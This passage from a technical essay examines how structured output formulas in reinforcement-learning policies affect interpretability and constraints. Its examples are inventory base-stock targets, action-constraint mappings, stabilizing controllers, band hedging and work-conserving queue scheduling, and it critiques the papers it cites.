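*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) gives reason for caution, though it tested a different task. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw its coefficients and others only its predictions. Those who saw a simple model with few features were better at predicting its output but didn't follow its advice more closely. People who saw the coefficients were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes,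 apparently because they had too much information to take in.

If planners respond the same way, a visible target would help them anticipate the network's orders but not necessarily catch a bad one. COEFF is probably harder to use than the models in that experiment because its weights can differ for every product and every day, while their coefficients were the same for every apartment. Inventory planners may do better than these participants, since they know their products and often learn of a late delivery before the software does. But de Kok's experience with classical software suggests that a readable rule doesn't by itself lead to good corrections.

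A direct test would be fairly easy to run. One group of planners would see only the order, and another would also see the target and the subtraction. Both groups would then predict the order after a delivery is canceled and look for planted errors. If c is small, the second group should predict the order better. It is harder to predict which group would find more errors.

### The network behind the label

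Even if the target is steady and planners use it well, they can see why the order is 30 rather than 40 but not why the network outputs a target of 120 rather than 90. COEFF shows a little more, but a planner who sees a weight of 0.8 on the forecast still doesn't know why it isn't 0.5.

Wabartha and Pineau (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, reduce this problem by having a network select one set of coefficients from a short list at each step. A reader can examine the whole list in advance, which isn't possible with an ordinary network; a small one they examined used around 950 different sets in 1,000 steps. On a benchmark of simulated robots, a policy with 8 sets scored 0.81 and one with 64 sets scored 0.85, compared with 0.87 for a standard network.

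The selection of coefficients remains opaque. Wabartha and Pineau point out that a feature can have a coefficient of zero and still help decide which set of coefficients applies. Likewise, a forecast with a weight of zero in COEFF can still affect the order, because the network also uses the forecast to compute the other weights.

A policy made of logical rules has no hidden computation behind its named outputs. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) trains a network whose units behave like "and" and "or", then converts it into rules. In a small corridor where one square reverses the controls, the complete policy is "go left on square 1, otherwise go right". A reader can check every decision from input to action, and can also edit the rules and convert them back into a network.

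However, converting the network into rules sometimes fails or makes the policy worse. In a task with a corridor of doors, 6 of 32 training runs never produced a policy that could finish, and 1 of the other 26 didn't yield usable rules. In blackjack, the win rate fell from 42.2% for the network to 40.8% for the rules. These tasks are also tiny compared with Alibaba's.

Even rules don't fully solve the naming problem. In the door task, the inputs are too complex for simple rules, so another part of the network first creates conditions with names like "a_5". A program then searches for a definition of each condition in terms of what the network observes. One possible definition of a_5 is that there is no open door here and no closed door one step ahead.

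## Can people constrain decisions through the named output?

A planner can cap the target at 100 without knowing why the network set it to 120. With BASE, this means adding one step, replacing any target above 100 with 100 before subtracting the inventory position.

### What a cap on the target guarantees

Let p be the inventory position before ordering, μ the network's target and M the cap. The order is

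q = max(min(μ, M) − p, 0),

so the position after ordering is

p + q = max(min(μ, M), p).

If the learned target is capped at M and the current inventory position is p, the position after ordering can never exceed the larger of M and p. With a cap of 100, a position of 90 and a learned target of 120, the order falls from 30 to 10. If the position is already 130, the cap can't remove the extra stock, but it blocks new orders until the position drops below 100.

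Sales only lower the inventory position, so a shop that starts at or below 100 stays there unless customers return goods or someone places an order by hand. Stock on the shelf can't exceed 100 units either, so a storeroom that holds 100 never overflows.

The proof uses no facts about μ, so planners can rely on the cap even if they have no reason to trust the label. The cap works for an untrained network, for one trained on faulty data, and for one whose "target" is really the position plus 30.

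A floor works the same way. If the formula raises every target below 60 to 60, the position after ordering is always at least 60. That doesn't guarantee goods on the shelf, because some of the 60 units may not arrive for days.

### The same limit on an ordinary network

A plain network can obey the same cap if the designer clips its order at max(M − p, 0). At a position of 90, an order of 30 again becomes 10. For any policy, capping the target in BASE gives the same decisions as clipping the order of the equivalent plain network, so remapping doesn't let designers constrain decisions in any new way.

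The named output makes the limit easier to state. In BASE the limit is always 100, but in the plain design it changes with the position, from 60 units at a position of 40 to 10 at 90 and zero at 110. Software can subtract the position from 100, but planners who review the limits would rather see one number they recognize.

The plain network has the advantage when the limit applies to the order itself. If a supplier ships at most 30 units at a time, the plain network's limit is a fixed 30, while the limit on the BASE target is p + 30, which changes with the stock. A designer should therefore choose the named quantity partly based on which limits people will want to set.

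A company with a million product-warehouse pairs can't choose each cap by hand, but it could cap every target at three weeks of forecast demand. The cap would then be 60 units for a product with forecast demand of 20 units a week, and 60,000 for one with forecast demand of 20,000.

Any cap that changes a decision restricts the policies the network can represent, as the ceiling did in the synthetic experiments. This holds for any formula, because guaranteeing that the shop never orders above 100 means the network cannot represent a policy that does. The claim that BASE works "without constraining the space of achievable policies" can therefore be true only if nobody uses the target to limit decisions.

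At best, a design keeps every policy that obeys the limit and excludes all others. BASE with a cap does this. When the position p is below M, targets between p and M produce every order from 0 to M − p.

### Capping a trained network or training under the cap

A planner can cap a finished network immediately. Training under the limit takes longer, but it lets the network adjust its other decisions.

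Suppose a supplier introduces a limit of 30 units per order. The shop sells 20 units between orders, its position is now 70, and it normally orders up to 90. For a promotion, it needs a position of 150 after the third order from now. A network trained without the limit orders 20 twice and then 80, but the limit cuts the third order to 30, so the position reaches only 100. A network trained under the limit can order 30 all three times and reach 120.

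A cap on the position leaves less room for this kind of preparation, because stock that the shop orders early counts toward the same limit. Adding such a cap after training probably worsens results only slightly, although Xie and colleagues don't test this. In their synthetic experiments, they apply the cap throughout training.

How the training method handles the limit can greatly affect performance. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 methods on simulated robots with limits on their joints. Several methods replace a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. In one version, the critic learned only from the corrected actions, while the policy's updates ignored the correction. On a running robot with a limit on total joint power, this version scored 6,062, compared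 with 8,255 when the critic learned from the actions the policy originally chose. On a walking robot with two limits, the scores were 856 and 3,959, respectively.

For BASE with a cap of 100, the benchmark suggests storing the learned target of 120 as the action, rather than the 100 that the formula uses. This is because a critic that never receives a target of 120 has no basis for rating one.

Clipping also causes action aliasing, since every target above 100 leads to the same order. A smooth formula such as 50(1 + tanh u), where u is the raw output, keeps the target between 0 and 100 without a completely flat region. Kasaura and colleagues note that existing software commonly handles fixed ranges this way. This gives BASE a small practical advantage, because a stock limit sets a fixed range for the output in BASE but a changing one in the plain design.

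### How Alibaba passes on its goals

Alibaba steers its network by other means: its goals for service and turnover act as weights in the costs that the network trains on.

If managers put more weight on turnover, the next version of the network will tend to hold less stock, but the weight doesn't set a limit. Nobody knows how much less stock the network will hold until training is over, and no single order is guaranteed to be smaller. Weights do suit goals that concern averages, such as reducing stockouts across 100,000 products, which a company can't achieve by capping the target for one product.

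Xie and colleagues don't describe planners capping or editing targets, so the Tmall rollout provides no evidence on whether people can control decisions well through the named quantity.

### Why positive weights don't make orders rise with demand

Some sensible-sounding limits guarantee much less than a cap does. For example, forcing all the weights to be positive does not guarantee that a COEFF order rises with demand, as it should. Suppose the only feature is a demand forecast f, and the network has learned the weight 100/f². This weight is always positive, but the order is 100/f² × f = 100/f, which falls as the forecast rises.

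| Forecast | Weight | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 5 |

The order halves whenever the forecast doubles. This happens because the network can change the weight when the forecast changes, as with the drifting weights described earlier. Here the order rises with the forecast f only if the weight falls more slowly than 1/f, and a rule about the weight's sign doesn't ensure that.

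Positive weights would be enough if the network computed them without seeing the demand features, for example from only the stock and the product's category. But the order would then have to be linear in each demand feature, which is a severe restriction.

Limiting the weight to a narrow range partly guarantees that the order rises with the forecast. If the weight must lie between 1 and 1.5, the order is at most 15 at a forecast of 10 and at least 20 at a forecast of 20, so doubling the forecast always raises the order. But if the forecast rises only from 10 to 11, the order could still fall from 15 to 11.

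The cap works because it compares a target with a known number in one state at a time. A rule such as "orders should rise with demand" compares decisions in two different states. A formula that treats each state separately can enforce such a rule only between states that are far apart, unless it leaves the network very little freedom.

### Limits that change with the state

Suppose two products share a storeroom with space for 60 more units. The orders q₁ and q₂ can't be negative, and their sum can't exceed 60. On a graph, the allowed pairs form a triangle, which shrinks as the storeroom fills.

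Capping each order at 30 would respect the limit, but it would exclude allowed pairs such as 50 and 10. Moving each forbidden pair to the nearest allowed one keeps all the allowed pairs but increases aliasing. A third option is a formula that stretches or shrinks a fixed shape to fit the allowed set, so that every allowed pair corresponds to exactly one raw output.

Richter, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping*, give such a formula. Let the raw output be a point in the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and let d be the arrow from the center of the square to that point. The formula then works as follows:

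1. Find α, the number by which d must be multiplied to reach the edge of the square.
2. Choose a point c inside the allowed set.
3. Find β, the number by which d must be multiplied to reach the edge of the allowed set when starting from c.
4. Output c + (β/α)d.

For the raw output (0.5, 0), α is 2 because the point lies halfway to the edge. In the triangle, we can take c = (20, 20). The edge directly to the right of c is at (40, 20), so β is 40 and the orders are (20, 20) + 20 × (0.5, 0) = (30, 20), again halfway to the edge. If the free space drops to 30 units and c becomes (10, 10), the same raw output gives orders of 15 and 10.

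Running the steps backwards recovers the raw output from the orders, so each allowed pair comes from exactly one raw output. The proof requires the allowed set to be bounded, to include its edges, to have an interior, and to be *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed points stays inside the set. When the storeroom is full, the triangle shrinks to a single point, which has no interior, so the proof doesn't apply. Richter and colleagues also add a step that turns the arrow d to suit the shape of the allowed set, because otherwise raw outputs bunch together in the narrow parts of a long, thin set.

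The method was built for a table-tennis robot with eight joints. Every 32 milliseconds, the network sets a target position and velocity for each joint to reach by the end of the interval. An optimizer then plans the movement within limits on position, velocity, acceleration and *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. Each joint can reach only a small region of positions and velocities in that time, and that region depends on how the joint is already moving. The mapping and planning take about 25 microseconds per joint on average.

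In simulation, Richter and colleagues compared this design with one in which the network could choose any position and velocity in the joint's full range, and the optimizer matched them as closely as possible. They also tested three simpler designs that controlled only one quantity per joint. Over five training runs per design, the new formula gave significantly better return rates, topspin and ball speed than the others, but backspin and aim did not differ significantly. The advantage persisted with a stronger training method and grew when the network made decisions only every 128 milliseconds.

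The formula also makes the output's name more accurate, because with the feasible mapping the plan always ends at the named position and velocity. In the full-range design, the network may output a position that the joint never reaches, just as a BASE target of 70 has no definite meaning when the position is already 90.

The same idea would give BASE a target of p + v(M − p), where the network chooses v between 0 and 1. Whenever the position p is below the cap M, the position after ordering would equal the target. But a constant output would no longer produce a base-stock policy. With v fixed at 0.5 and a cap of 100, for example, the target is 70 at a position of 40 and 95 at a position of 90. BASE would therefore lose the helpful starting point that seems to explain much of its success in training.

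An action that obeys every limit now can also make it impossible to obey them later. For example, a joint moving at full speed near the end of its range may be unable to brake in time. Richter and colleagues point out that their formula guarantees only that the current step is possible. To protect later steps, they require each movement to end in a state from which the joint can keep obeying the limits indefinitely.

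Similar maps don't always train well. Kasaura and colleagues tested a formula that also shrinks actions toward a center. On one robot-arm task, it scored 17.79 with the training method TD3 but −2.26 with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that encourages varied actions. A simpler approach, which corrects forbidden actions and adds a penalty, scored about 18.5 with either method. Kasaura and colleagues left the cause for future work.

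### Learning the map

The stretching formula fails when the allowed set is not convex, for example when it has a hole. In *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025) instead learn the map with a second network, a *normalizing flow*, which is built so that its calculation can be reversed. For each state, it turns random points from a bell-shaped distribution into actions.

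The designer trains the flow before the policy. The training objective penalizes actions in proportion to how far they break the limits, and rewards the flow for spreading out its outputs. Without that reward, the flow could satisfy the limits by mapping every point to the same allowed action. The designer needs only a way to measure how far an action breaks the limits, not a collection of allowed actions.

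On a robot-arm task with a non-convex limit, 0.01% of the actions during training broke the limit, compared with 24.79 to 98.15% for four earlier methods. On a running-robot task, 5.04% did, compared with 9.73 to 73.57%. The policies earned about as much reward as those from the earlier methods. On two of the eight tasks with known limits, a baseline had fewer violations.

These figures describe actions before a final correction, which Brahmanage and colleagues still need because the learned map is approximate. The correction provides the guarantee, and the flow mainly reduces how often actions need correcting.

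The correction is unreliable when the limit applies to the next state and the system has to learn from experience which actions are safe. In two simulated spaceship tasks of this kind, 12.06% and 10.78% of episodes ended in a violation even after correction, compared with 23.71% and 13.60% for the best earlier methods. The flow therefore reduced violations but did not enforce a hard limit.

### Policies that can't run out of control

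Some limits concern the whole future. For example, a rule might forbid stock from growing endlessly, as it would at a shop that always orders 25 units and sells 20. Engineers call a policy *stabilizing* if, roughly, limited disturbances can cause only limited deviations. Control theory has formulas that produce all the stabilizing policies of a system and no others.

Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Neural System Level Synthesis*, start with a simple policy K that already stabilizes the system. At each step, a model predicts the next state, and the difference between the actual state and the prediction is the disturbance w. The decision is

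u = K(x) + N(w),

where x is the state and N is a network that receives the disturbances so far. N must be stable, meaning that limited disturbances produce limited corrections.

Every such policy is stabilizing because the disturbances come from outside and the network's decisions can't make them larger. The network's corrections therefore stay limited, and K keeps the system stable under limited corrections.

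The formula can also represent every stabilizing policy, provided that K is a stable function of the states. Under any stabilizing policy, the disturbances determine all the states, X(w), and all the decisions, U(w). Choosing N(w) = U(w) − K(X(w)) reproduces those decisions exactly, and N is stable because X, U and K are.

In a shop, K could be "order up to 60", with a model that predicts sales of 20 per period. If the shop sells 26, the position is 6 units lower than predicted, so w = −6. While orders stay positive, the position after ordering is 60 + N(w), so the network's output is how far to move the target in response to surprises in demand. To reproduce "always order 30", N would have to equal p − 30. Since the position would grow by about 10 units per period, N would have to grow without limit, which a stable network can't do.

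For a single product, setting a floor and a cap on the BASE target prevents runaway stock more easily than the more general formula does. The formula is useful for machines, where no simple range of actions guarantees stability.

It relies on an exact model of the system and full knowledge of the state. In practice, N is a *recurrent equilibrium network*, a network with memory that remains stable whatever values training gives its parameters. Furieri and colleagues warn that these networks may cover far less than the full set of stable functions. The trained policies are certain to stabilize the system, but training may be unable to find some other policies that would also do so.

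They trained the design to steer two vehicles through a narrow valley, using simulations of 100 steps. In runs of 500 steps, the vehicles settled at their destinations both before and after training, so even the untrained network was safe in this sense. (Avoiding collisions was part of the cost, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.)

*Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) had already combined such networks with the Youla parameterization, a classic description of all the controllers that stabilize a linear system. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to systems with incomplete measurements. An *observer*, a running estimate of the state, predicts the next measurement, and the network reacts to the difference between the predicted and actual measurements.

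A stricter form of stability requires runs that start differently but receive the same inputs to converge, and small changes in the inputs to have limited effects. For linear systems, and for nonlinear ones with perfect measurements and an exact model, the formula provably produces all the policies with this property and no others.

The result fails when a nonlinear system has incomplete measurements and unknown disturbances. The network's decisions can then affect the observer's errors, which in turn affect the network's decisions. Barbara and colleagues give an example in which two runs with the same constant disturbance never converge. Their design still limits how far the system moves from its undisturbed path, and that limit depends on the size of the disturbances.

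The paper's experiments show why a built-in stability guarantee can be useful. In one task, the training objective penalized only control effort, so the best-scoring policy was to do nothing, which made the system unstable. The network with the guarantee reduced control effort and kept the system stable. Another task compared it with a network that reacted directly to the measurements and had no guarantee. Some policies without the guarantee seemed to perform well over the 100 seconds used in training but became unstable in longer runs.

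When the model is inaccurate, a further restriction is needed. To balance a pole whose mass could be anywhere between 0.14 and 0.35 kg, Barbara and colleagues had to limit how strongly the network could respond to surprises. The policy then remained stable across the whole range and performed nearly as well as the best fixed controller designed with knowledge of the mass. Guaranteeing stability for a network that reacted directly to the measurements required much tighter limits, and that network performed far worse as a result.

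## What is gained when the structure does rule policies out?

A restriction does no harm if it excludes only policies that nobody should want. Two designs, one for financial hedging and one for queues, restrict the network in ways that older theory supports.

### Hedging when every trade costs money

Suppose a bank sells a *call option*, which gives a customer the right to buy one share for $100 in a month. If the share then trades at $110, the bank loses $10. If it trades below $100, the customer lets the option lapse. To protect itself, the bank holds part of a share. When the price rises, the gain on this holding offsets some of what the bank expects to owe.

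Black and Scholes's standard theory gives the fraction to hold, called *delta*. It is about 0.5 when the price is near $100, and moves toward 1 as the price rises and toward 0 as it falls. If trading were free, the bank would keep its holding equal to delta at all times. But each trade costs money and prices often reverse, so the bank would keep paying for trades that it soon reversed.

A cheaper policy leaves the holding alone while it is close enough to delta. Imaki, Imajo and colleagues (2021), in *No-Transaction Band Network*, build this idea into a network's output. The network produces a lower and an upper bound, and a formula computes the next holding:

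next holding = min(max(current holding, lower bound), upper bound).

With bounds of 0.45 and 0.55, a holding of 0.40 rises to 0.45, a holding of 0.70 falls to 0.55, and a holding of 0.50 stays the same.

BASE is a version of this formula with the target as the lower bound and no upper bound. The important difference is that BASE's network receives the stock list, while the band network doesn't receive the current holding. For an ordinary call option, the band network receives only the share price relative to the agreed price, the time left, and the volatility, which measures how much the price fluctuates.

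### What the band forbids

The band network cannot represent the policy "halve the holding". It would need an upper bound of 0.4 to reduce a holding of 0.8 to 0.4, but an upper bound of 0.2 to reduce a holding of 0.4 to 0.2. If the market is the same, the network has the same inputs and must produce the same bounds for both holdings.

It also cannot leave a holding of 0.46 unchanged while moving holdings of 0.40 and 0.70 to 0.50. For each state of the market, it can choose only where the band begins and ends.

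If the network received the current holding, it could set both bounds to whatever holding a policy calls for, so the formula would no longer rule out any policy.

A complete record of past prices would have almost the same effect. The bank starts with no shares and the policy is deterministic, so past prices determine every trade and therefore the current holding. A network given the full record could compute the current holding and again set both bounds to the target holding. To keep the restriction, the designer has to withhold any information that would let the network reconstruct the current holding. The short list of inputs for the ordinary call option leaves this information out.

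Imaki and colleagues add a milder restriction in their experiments. They divide any negative network output by 100, then use the two outputs as the distances from delta to the bounds of the band. An output of −1 therefore moves a bound only 0.01 past delta, and in practice the band nearly always contains delta.

### Why the excluded policies are no loss

The argument for a band rests on comparing the price of a share with what one more share is worth to the bank, including the risk it removes. Suppose the price is $100 and trading costs 10 cents per share. If another share is worth $100.30 to the bank, it should buy until the next share is worth only $100.10. If another share is worth $99.80, it should sell until that value rises to $99.90. Between $99.90 and $100.10, any trade would cost the bank more than it gains.

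Each additional share is worth less than the one before, so the bank stops buying at one holding and stops selling at another. These two holdings are the bounds, and they don't depend on how many shares the bank starts with.

Imaki and colleagues prove that a band policy is optimal when the trading cost is proportional to the value traded, the time between trades is short, and both the option's payoff and the bank's *utility function* are smooth enough. The utility function describes how the bank weighs gains against losses. The proof also assumes that the value of additional shares declines steadily, which the researchers expect to hold when trading costs are small.

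When these conditions hold, some band policy is at least as good as every policy that the design excludes. The restriction then doesn't reduce the best achievable performance, provided that the network has the inputs it needs to place the bounds. The experiments use an exponential utility function, so the bank's past gains and losses don't affect the best band, and the network doesn't need them as inputs.

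### Learning to do nothing

Imaki and colleagues compared the band network with a plain network that receives the current holding and outputs the next one. Both trained on simulated prices, with 50,000 paths per simulation and one trade a day for 30 days. The band network reached its best result in fewer than 100 simulations, while the plain network had not converged after 1,000. Changing the size of the training steps by a factor of 100 didn't remove the advantage.

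One reason is that inaction is hard for a plain network. To avoid trading at a holding of 0.5132, it has to output exactly 0.5132, and any error causes a trade. With the band formula, the trade is exactly zero over a range of holdings.

This difference can be large when trading costs are high. The performance measure is the lowest price at which the bank would sell the option, so better hedging gives a lower price. For a share worth 1 and a trading cost of 0.67%, the price was 0.00057 higher than with free trading for the band network and 0.00177 higher for the plain network. The band network had learned to keep its holding near zero, because hedging at this cost wasn't worthwhile. The plain network could represent this simple policy too, but didn't learn it in 1,000 simulations.

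The comparison changes two things, since the plain network has an extra input and lacks the band formula. A test on real prices in *Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions* (Kumar, 2026) suggests that removing the input is not enough. Kumar compared classical policies with three networks that had no band and did not receive the current holding, using Bitcoin options with up to 24 hourly decisions each. The networks traded about 20.4 times per option on average, compared with 2.47 for a classical band policy. They didn't trade less often when trading was penalized during training, even though one penalty was 20 times as heavy as another.

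The classical band also lost less money, averaging $30 per option against $47 to $51 for the networks. Trading costs explain only about $2 of this difference, so the networks must also have chosen worse holdings. Every policy lost money, partly because Bitcoin rose strongly during the test, which covered only 16 days. One of the networks had no memory beyond the last four hours of market data, so it could not have represented a band. Kumar's results show that these networks didn't learn to refrain from trading, but not what adding a band to them would achieve.

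### Starting from a known width

Arzel and Lehdili (2026), in *Bridging Stochastic Control and Deep Hedging*, give the band network a better starting point. They use a formula by Whalley and Wilmott for the best distance from delta to each bound when trading costs are small:

h = (3λSΓ² / 2γ)^(1/3).

Here λ is the trading cost as a fraction of the value traded, S is the share price, γ is the bank's aversion to risk, and Γ, called *gamma*, is how fast delta changes with the price.

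The cube root comes from balancing risk against trading costs. Letting the holding drift a distance h from delta adds risk in proportion to h². A narrower band leads to more trading, which costs an amount proportional to λ/h. The sum is smallest when h³ is proportional to λ, so the band doubles in width when trading becomes eight times as expensive. For a one-year option in the experiments, with the share at the agreed price, delta is 0.54. The formula gives h = 0.18 at a trading cost of 0.1% and h = 0.39 at 1%.

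The network outputs a correction to h for each side. If both corrections are zero, the policy is the classical one. Training therefore starts from a sensible band, much as BASE often starts close to a base-stock policy.

Their second change replaces the band formula with a *soft clamp*, which is meant to avoid vanishing gradients when the holding is outside the band. If m is the middle of the band and h is now half its width, the next holding is

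m + h · tanh(β(x − m)/h),

where x is the current holding and β is 10. Arzel and Lehdili say that this closely approximates the ordinary formula and still gives a useful slope outside the band. The printed formula does neither, as a band from 0.4 to 0.6 shows:

| Current holding | Next holding, ordinary formula | Next holding, soft clamp | Slope of the soft clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 10 |
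| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.576 | 4.2 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.600 | 0.002 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.0000000000000002 |

The soft clamp pushes holdings inside the band toward its edges, when it should leave them alone. Outside the band, the slope is so small that single-precision arithmetic would round it to zero. A larger β pushes holdings even closer to the edges, because the formula approaches a sudden jump from one edge to the other at the midpoint. With β = 1, the clamp would behave roughly as described. A holding of 0.55 would move only to 0.546, and the slope at 0.70 would be 0.07.

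With the printed formula, the bank would trade almost every time the band moved. But Arzel and Lehdili report that their network traded much less often than the plain one, so their code may well use a different formula.

Their price comparison favors the band designs overall, though less consistently than they say. The table gives the lowest price at which the bank would sell the option, for a share worth 1:

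| Trading cost | Plain network | Basic band network | Band network with known width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.07983 | 0.08060 | 0.07965 |
| 0.1% | 0.08174 | 0.08131 | 0.08095 |
| 0.5% | 0.08426 | 0.08326 | 0.08338 |
| 1% | 0.08639 | 0.08597 | 0.08591 |
| 5% | 0.09005 | 0.08980 | 0.08878 |

Arzel and Lehdili say that the new design "consistently produces the lowest writer prices", but the basic band network's price is lower when the cost is 0.5%. The new design's lead at 1% is also doubtful, because another table in the same paper gives its price as 0.08597, the same as the basic band network's. The paper reports no error bars, so differences this small can't show which band design is better.

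Restricting the policy to a band helps when inaction is valuable, but can reduce accuracy when trading is free. In that case the correct price is 0.07966, and the basic band network misses it by 0.00094, compared with 0.00017 for the plain network. The band design still allows the best policy, since a band of zero width keeps the holding exactly at delta. But the network has to learn that width, and Arzel and Lehdili suggest that it needed more training to do so. The Whalley–Wilmott formula gives a width of zero from the start.

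### Never sending a server to an empty queue

A simpler restriction applies to queues. In a factory, hospital or computer network, jobs of different types wait in separate queues, and each server repeatedly chooses which queue to serve. A policy is *work-conserving* if no server is idle while a job it could do is waiting.

A plain network scores the queues and applies softmax, and nothing stops it from sending a server to an empty queue. Che, Dong and Namkoong (2024), in *Differentiable Discrete Event Simulation for Queuing Network Control*, prevent this with a *work-conserving softmax*. If νᵢⱼ is the score for sending server i to queue j, and xⱼ is the number of jobs in that queue, the probability is

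e^(νᵢⱼ) · 1{xⱼ > 0} / Σₗ e^(νᵢₗ) · 1{xₗ > 0},

where 1{xⱼ > 0} is 1 if the queue contains a job and 0 if it is empty. Suppose the ordinary probabilities for three queues are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the second queue is empty. The new formula removes the 0.7 and rescales the others to 2/3 and 1/3. (This follows the version that Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) give in *QGym*. The one that Che and colleagues print also caps every term at a tiny number, apparently by mistake, since servers would then choose at random among the queues with jobs.)

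Wasted service can make queues grow without limit. Suppose a server can complete 10 jobs an hour, and 8 jobs of type A and 1 of type B arrive each hour. An untrained plain network might divide the server's time equally between the two types. The server then completes only 5 type A jobs an hour, so the type A queue grows by 3 jobs an hour, while the server sits idle for most of the time assigned to type B. With the work-conserving formula, the server switches to type A whenever there is no type B job, so even an untrained policy keeps up with arrivals.

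Che and colleagues tested the formula with PPO on a simulated factory with six types of job, some of which return to earlier machines. With the plain design, the average number of jobs in the queues was around 1,000 and didn't improve with training. With the work-conserving softmax, the untrained network already did about as well as the *cμ rule*, a classical policy that prioritizes jobs with a high waiting cost c and a high service rate μ. After training, it averaged 13.6 jobs, compared with 17.4 for the cμ rule.

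Che and colleagues say that restricted PPO beat the standard policies in every problem they tried, but their figures don't support this. In larger versions of the same factory, the cμ rule had shorter queues than restricted PPO with 21, 24 and 27 types of job, although only the last difference is clear (71.1 jobs against 75.8). The restriction is unlikely to be the cause, because a network with the same restriction but a more accurate training method beat the cμ rule in all three cases.

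*QGym*, a benchmark by an overlapping team, also gives mixed results. Plain PPO failed to keep the queues under control in any setting, while restricted PPO won 77% of its comparisons with classical policies. But on a hospital model with 497 beds, restricted PPO averaged about 23,000 patients in the queues, against 440 for the cμ rule and 24,000 for plain PPO. Keeping servers busy doesn't help much if they work on the wrong jobs, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that work conservation doesn't always guarantee stable queues.

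### When a server should wait

The work-conserving softmax excludes every policy that idles a server on purpose, and sometimes idling is the best choice. Suppose a machine is free at 9:00 with a ten-hour routine job waiting, and an urgent one-hour job will arrive at 10:00. Each hour before completion costs $1 for the routine job and $20 for the urgent one. If the machine starts the routine job at once and can't interrupt it, the urgent job finishes at 20:00 and the total cost is $10 + $200 = $210. If the machine waits for the urgent job, the total is $12 + $20 = $32. If it can interrupt the routine job, it should start that job at once and switch to the urgent one at 10:00, which lowers the total to $31.

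Idling can help even when machines can interrupt jobs. Suppose a part needs an hour on machine 1 and then goes to machine 2, which is busy for the next three hours. Each hour the part spends at machine 1, waiting or being processed, costs $1. Each hour in the queue for machine 2 costs $5, because the part has to stay refrigerated there. If machine 1 processes the part immediately, the cost is $1 + 2 × $5 = $11 by the time machine 2 is free. If machine 1 waits two hours first, the cost is $3.

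Neither reason seems to matter much in these benchmarks, because every waiting job has the same holding cost in every queue and the *QGym* simulator can pause a job and resume it later. The restriction therefore probably excludes few useful policies, but this would need checking for a factory where storage between machines is expensive.

A newer design, from *Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization for Scheduling in Queueing Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Ying, 2026), allows more idling. It requires only that at least one server in the network works on a waiting job, so machine 1 could wait while machine 2 is busy.

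They guarantee stability in another way, by switching from the learned policy to *back-pressure* when the total number of jobs passes a set threshold. Back-pressure is a classical rule that compares each queue with the one its jobs join next. A queue's weight is its service rate times the difference between the two lengths, and each server serves the queue with the largest weight. For example, if service rates are equal, a queue of 5 whose jobs then leave the system takes priority over a queue of 12 that feeds a queue of 10.

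Wang and colleagues prove that the average cost stays finite for any learned policy of this kind, as long as each server has enough capacity for the work that reaches it. The work-conserving softmax has no such general guarantee. Wang and colleagues obtain theirs by replacing all learned decisions above the threshold with back-pressure, which may be far from the best policy there.

### Why the bounds mean what they say

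A trader who reads bounds of 0.45 and 0.55 can predict the next holding from any current holding. If the records are wrong and the bank holds 0.40 rather than 0.50, the trader knows that the bank will buy 0.05. The correction can't change the bounds, because the network doesn't receive the holding. In BASE, correcting the holding can also change the target.

The label is more reliable because the network lacks the input it would need to undo the formula. With the work-conserving softmax, the network does receive the queue lengths, but no score can give an empty queue a positive probability. This guarantees one fact about the policy but doesn't make the scores easier to interpret.

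Even the band's bounds can be partly arbitrary. When trading is so expensive that the bank never buys a share, the upper bound never affects a decision. Training then doesn't push the bound toward any particular value, so a trader shouldn't read much into where it ends up.

A designer could make BASE's target equally firm by withholding the stock list from the network, along with any record of past orders and sales from which it could work out the stock. A missing delivery would then never change the target, but Shops A and B would again have to order the same amount.

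## What happens when the built-in structure does not fit the problem?

A base-stock rule with a fixed target counts every unit in the inventory position equally. This is a mistake when some units will be less useful than others by the time they are needed, and a network that never receives the stock list can't correct it. The mistake seems to cost well under 1% for some perishable goods, but when lead times are very long, a rule that ignores the stock altogether can do better than any fixed target.

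### Units that count for less than one

Suppose a shop's sandwiches keep for two days, and ten are left from yesterday. The shop can sell those ten only today, but it can sell fresh ones today or tomorrow, so ten old sandwiches replace fewer than ten fresh ones. If the shop orders 30 when its shelf is empty, it might do best to order 24 with these ten left. With a fixed target of 30, it would order 20.

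Lost sales with a lead time produce the same pattern. Let q be the best order, y(0) the stock on the shelf, and y(k) the stock arriving in k days. For a lead time of L days, *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* gives these limits from older theory:

−1 ≤ ∂q/∂y(L−1) ≤ … ≤ ∂q/∂y(1) ≤ ∂q/∂y(0) ≤ 0.

Each term is the change in the best order when there is one extra unit of that kind. An extra unit never raises the order and lowers it by at most one unit. Recently ordered units lower it most, because they will probably still be there when today's order arrives, while units on the shelf may have sold by then. Shop B should therefore order less than Shop A, because all 90 of Shop B's units are still on their way. The same chain holds for perishable goods, where fresher units lower the order more.

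In BASE, the target is the order plus the position, so if the order falls by 0.6 for each extra unit of stock, the target rises by 0.4. These limits put c, again the change in the target for each extra unit of stock, between 0 and 1. In the sandwich shop, c is 0.4.

A different problem arises when a shop has two suppliers, one fast and expensive, the other slow and cheap. If their lead times differ by a single period and customers wait for out-of-stock goods, two base-stock levels are optimal. The shop orders up to the first level from the fast supplier, then up to a higher level from the slow one. When the lead times are further apart, the best orders depend on when each pending delivery is due, because a delivery due tomorrow can make an order from the fast supplier unnecessary, while one due in eight weeks can't.

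### When the stock hardly matters

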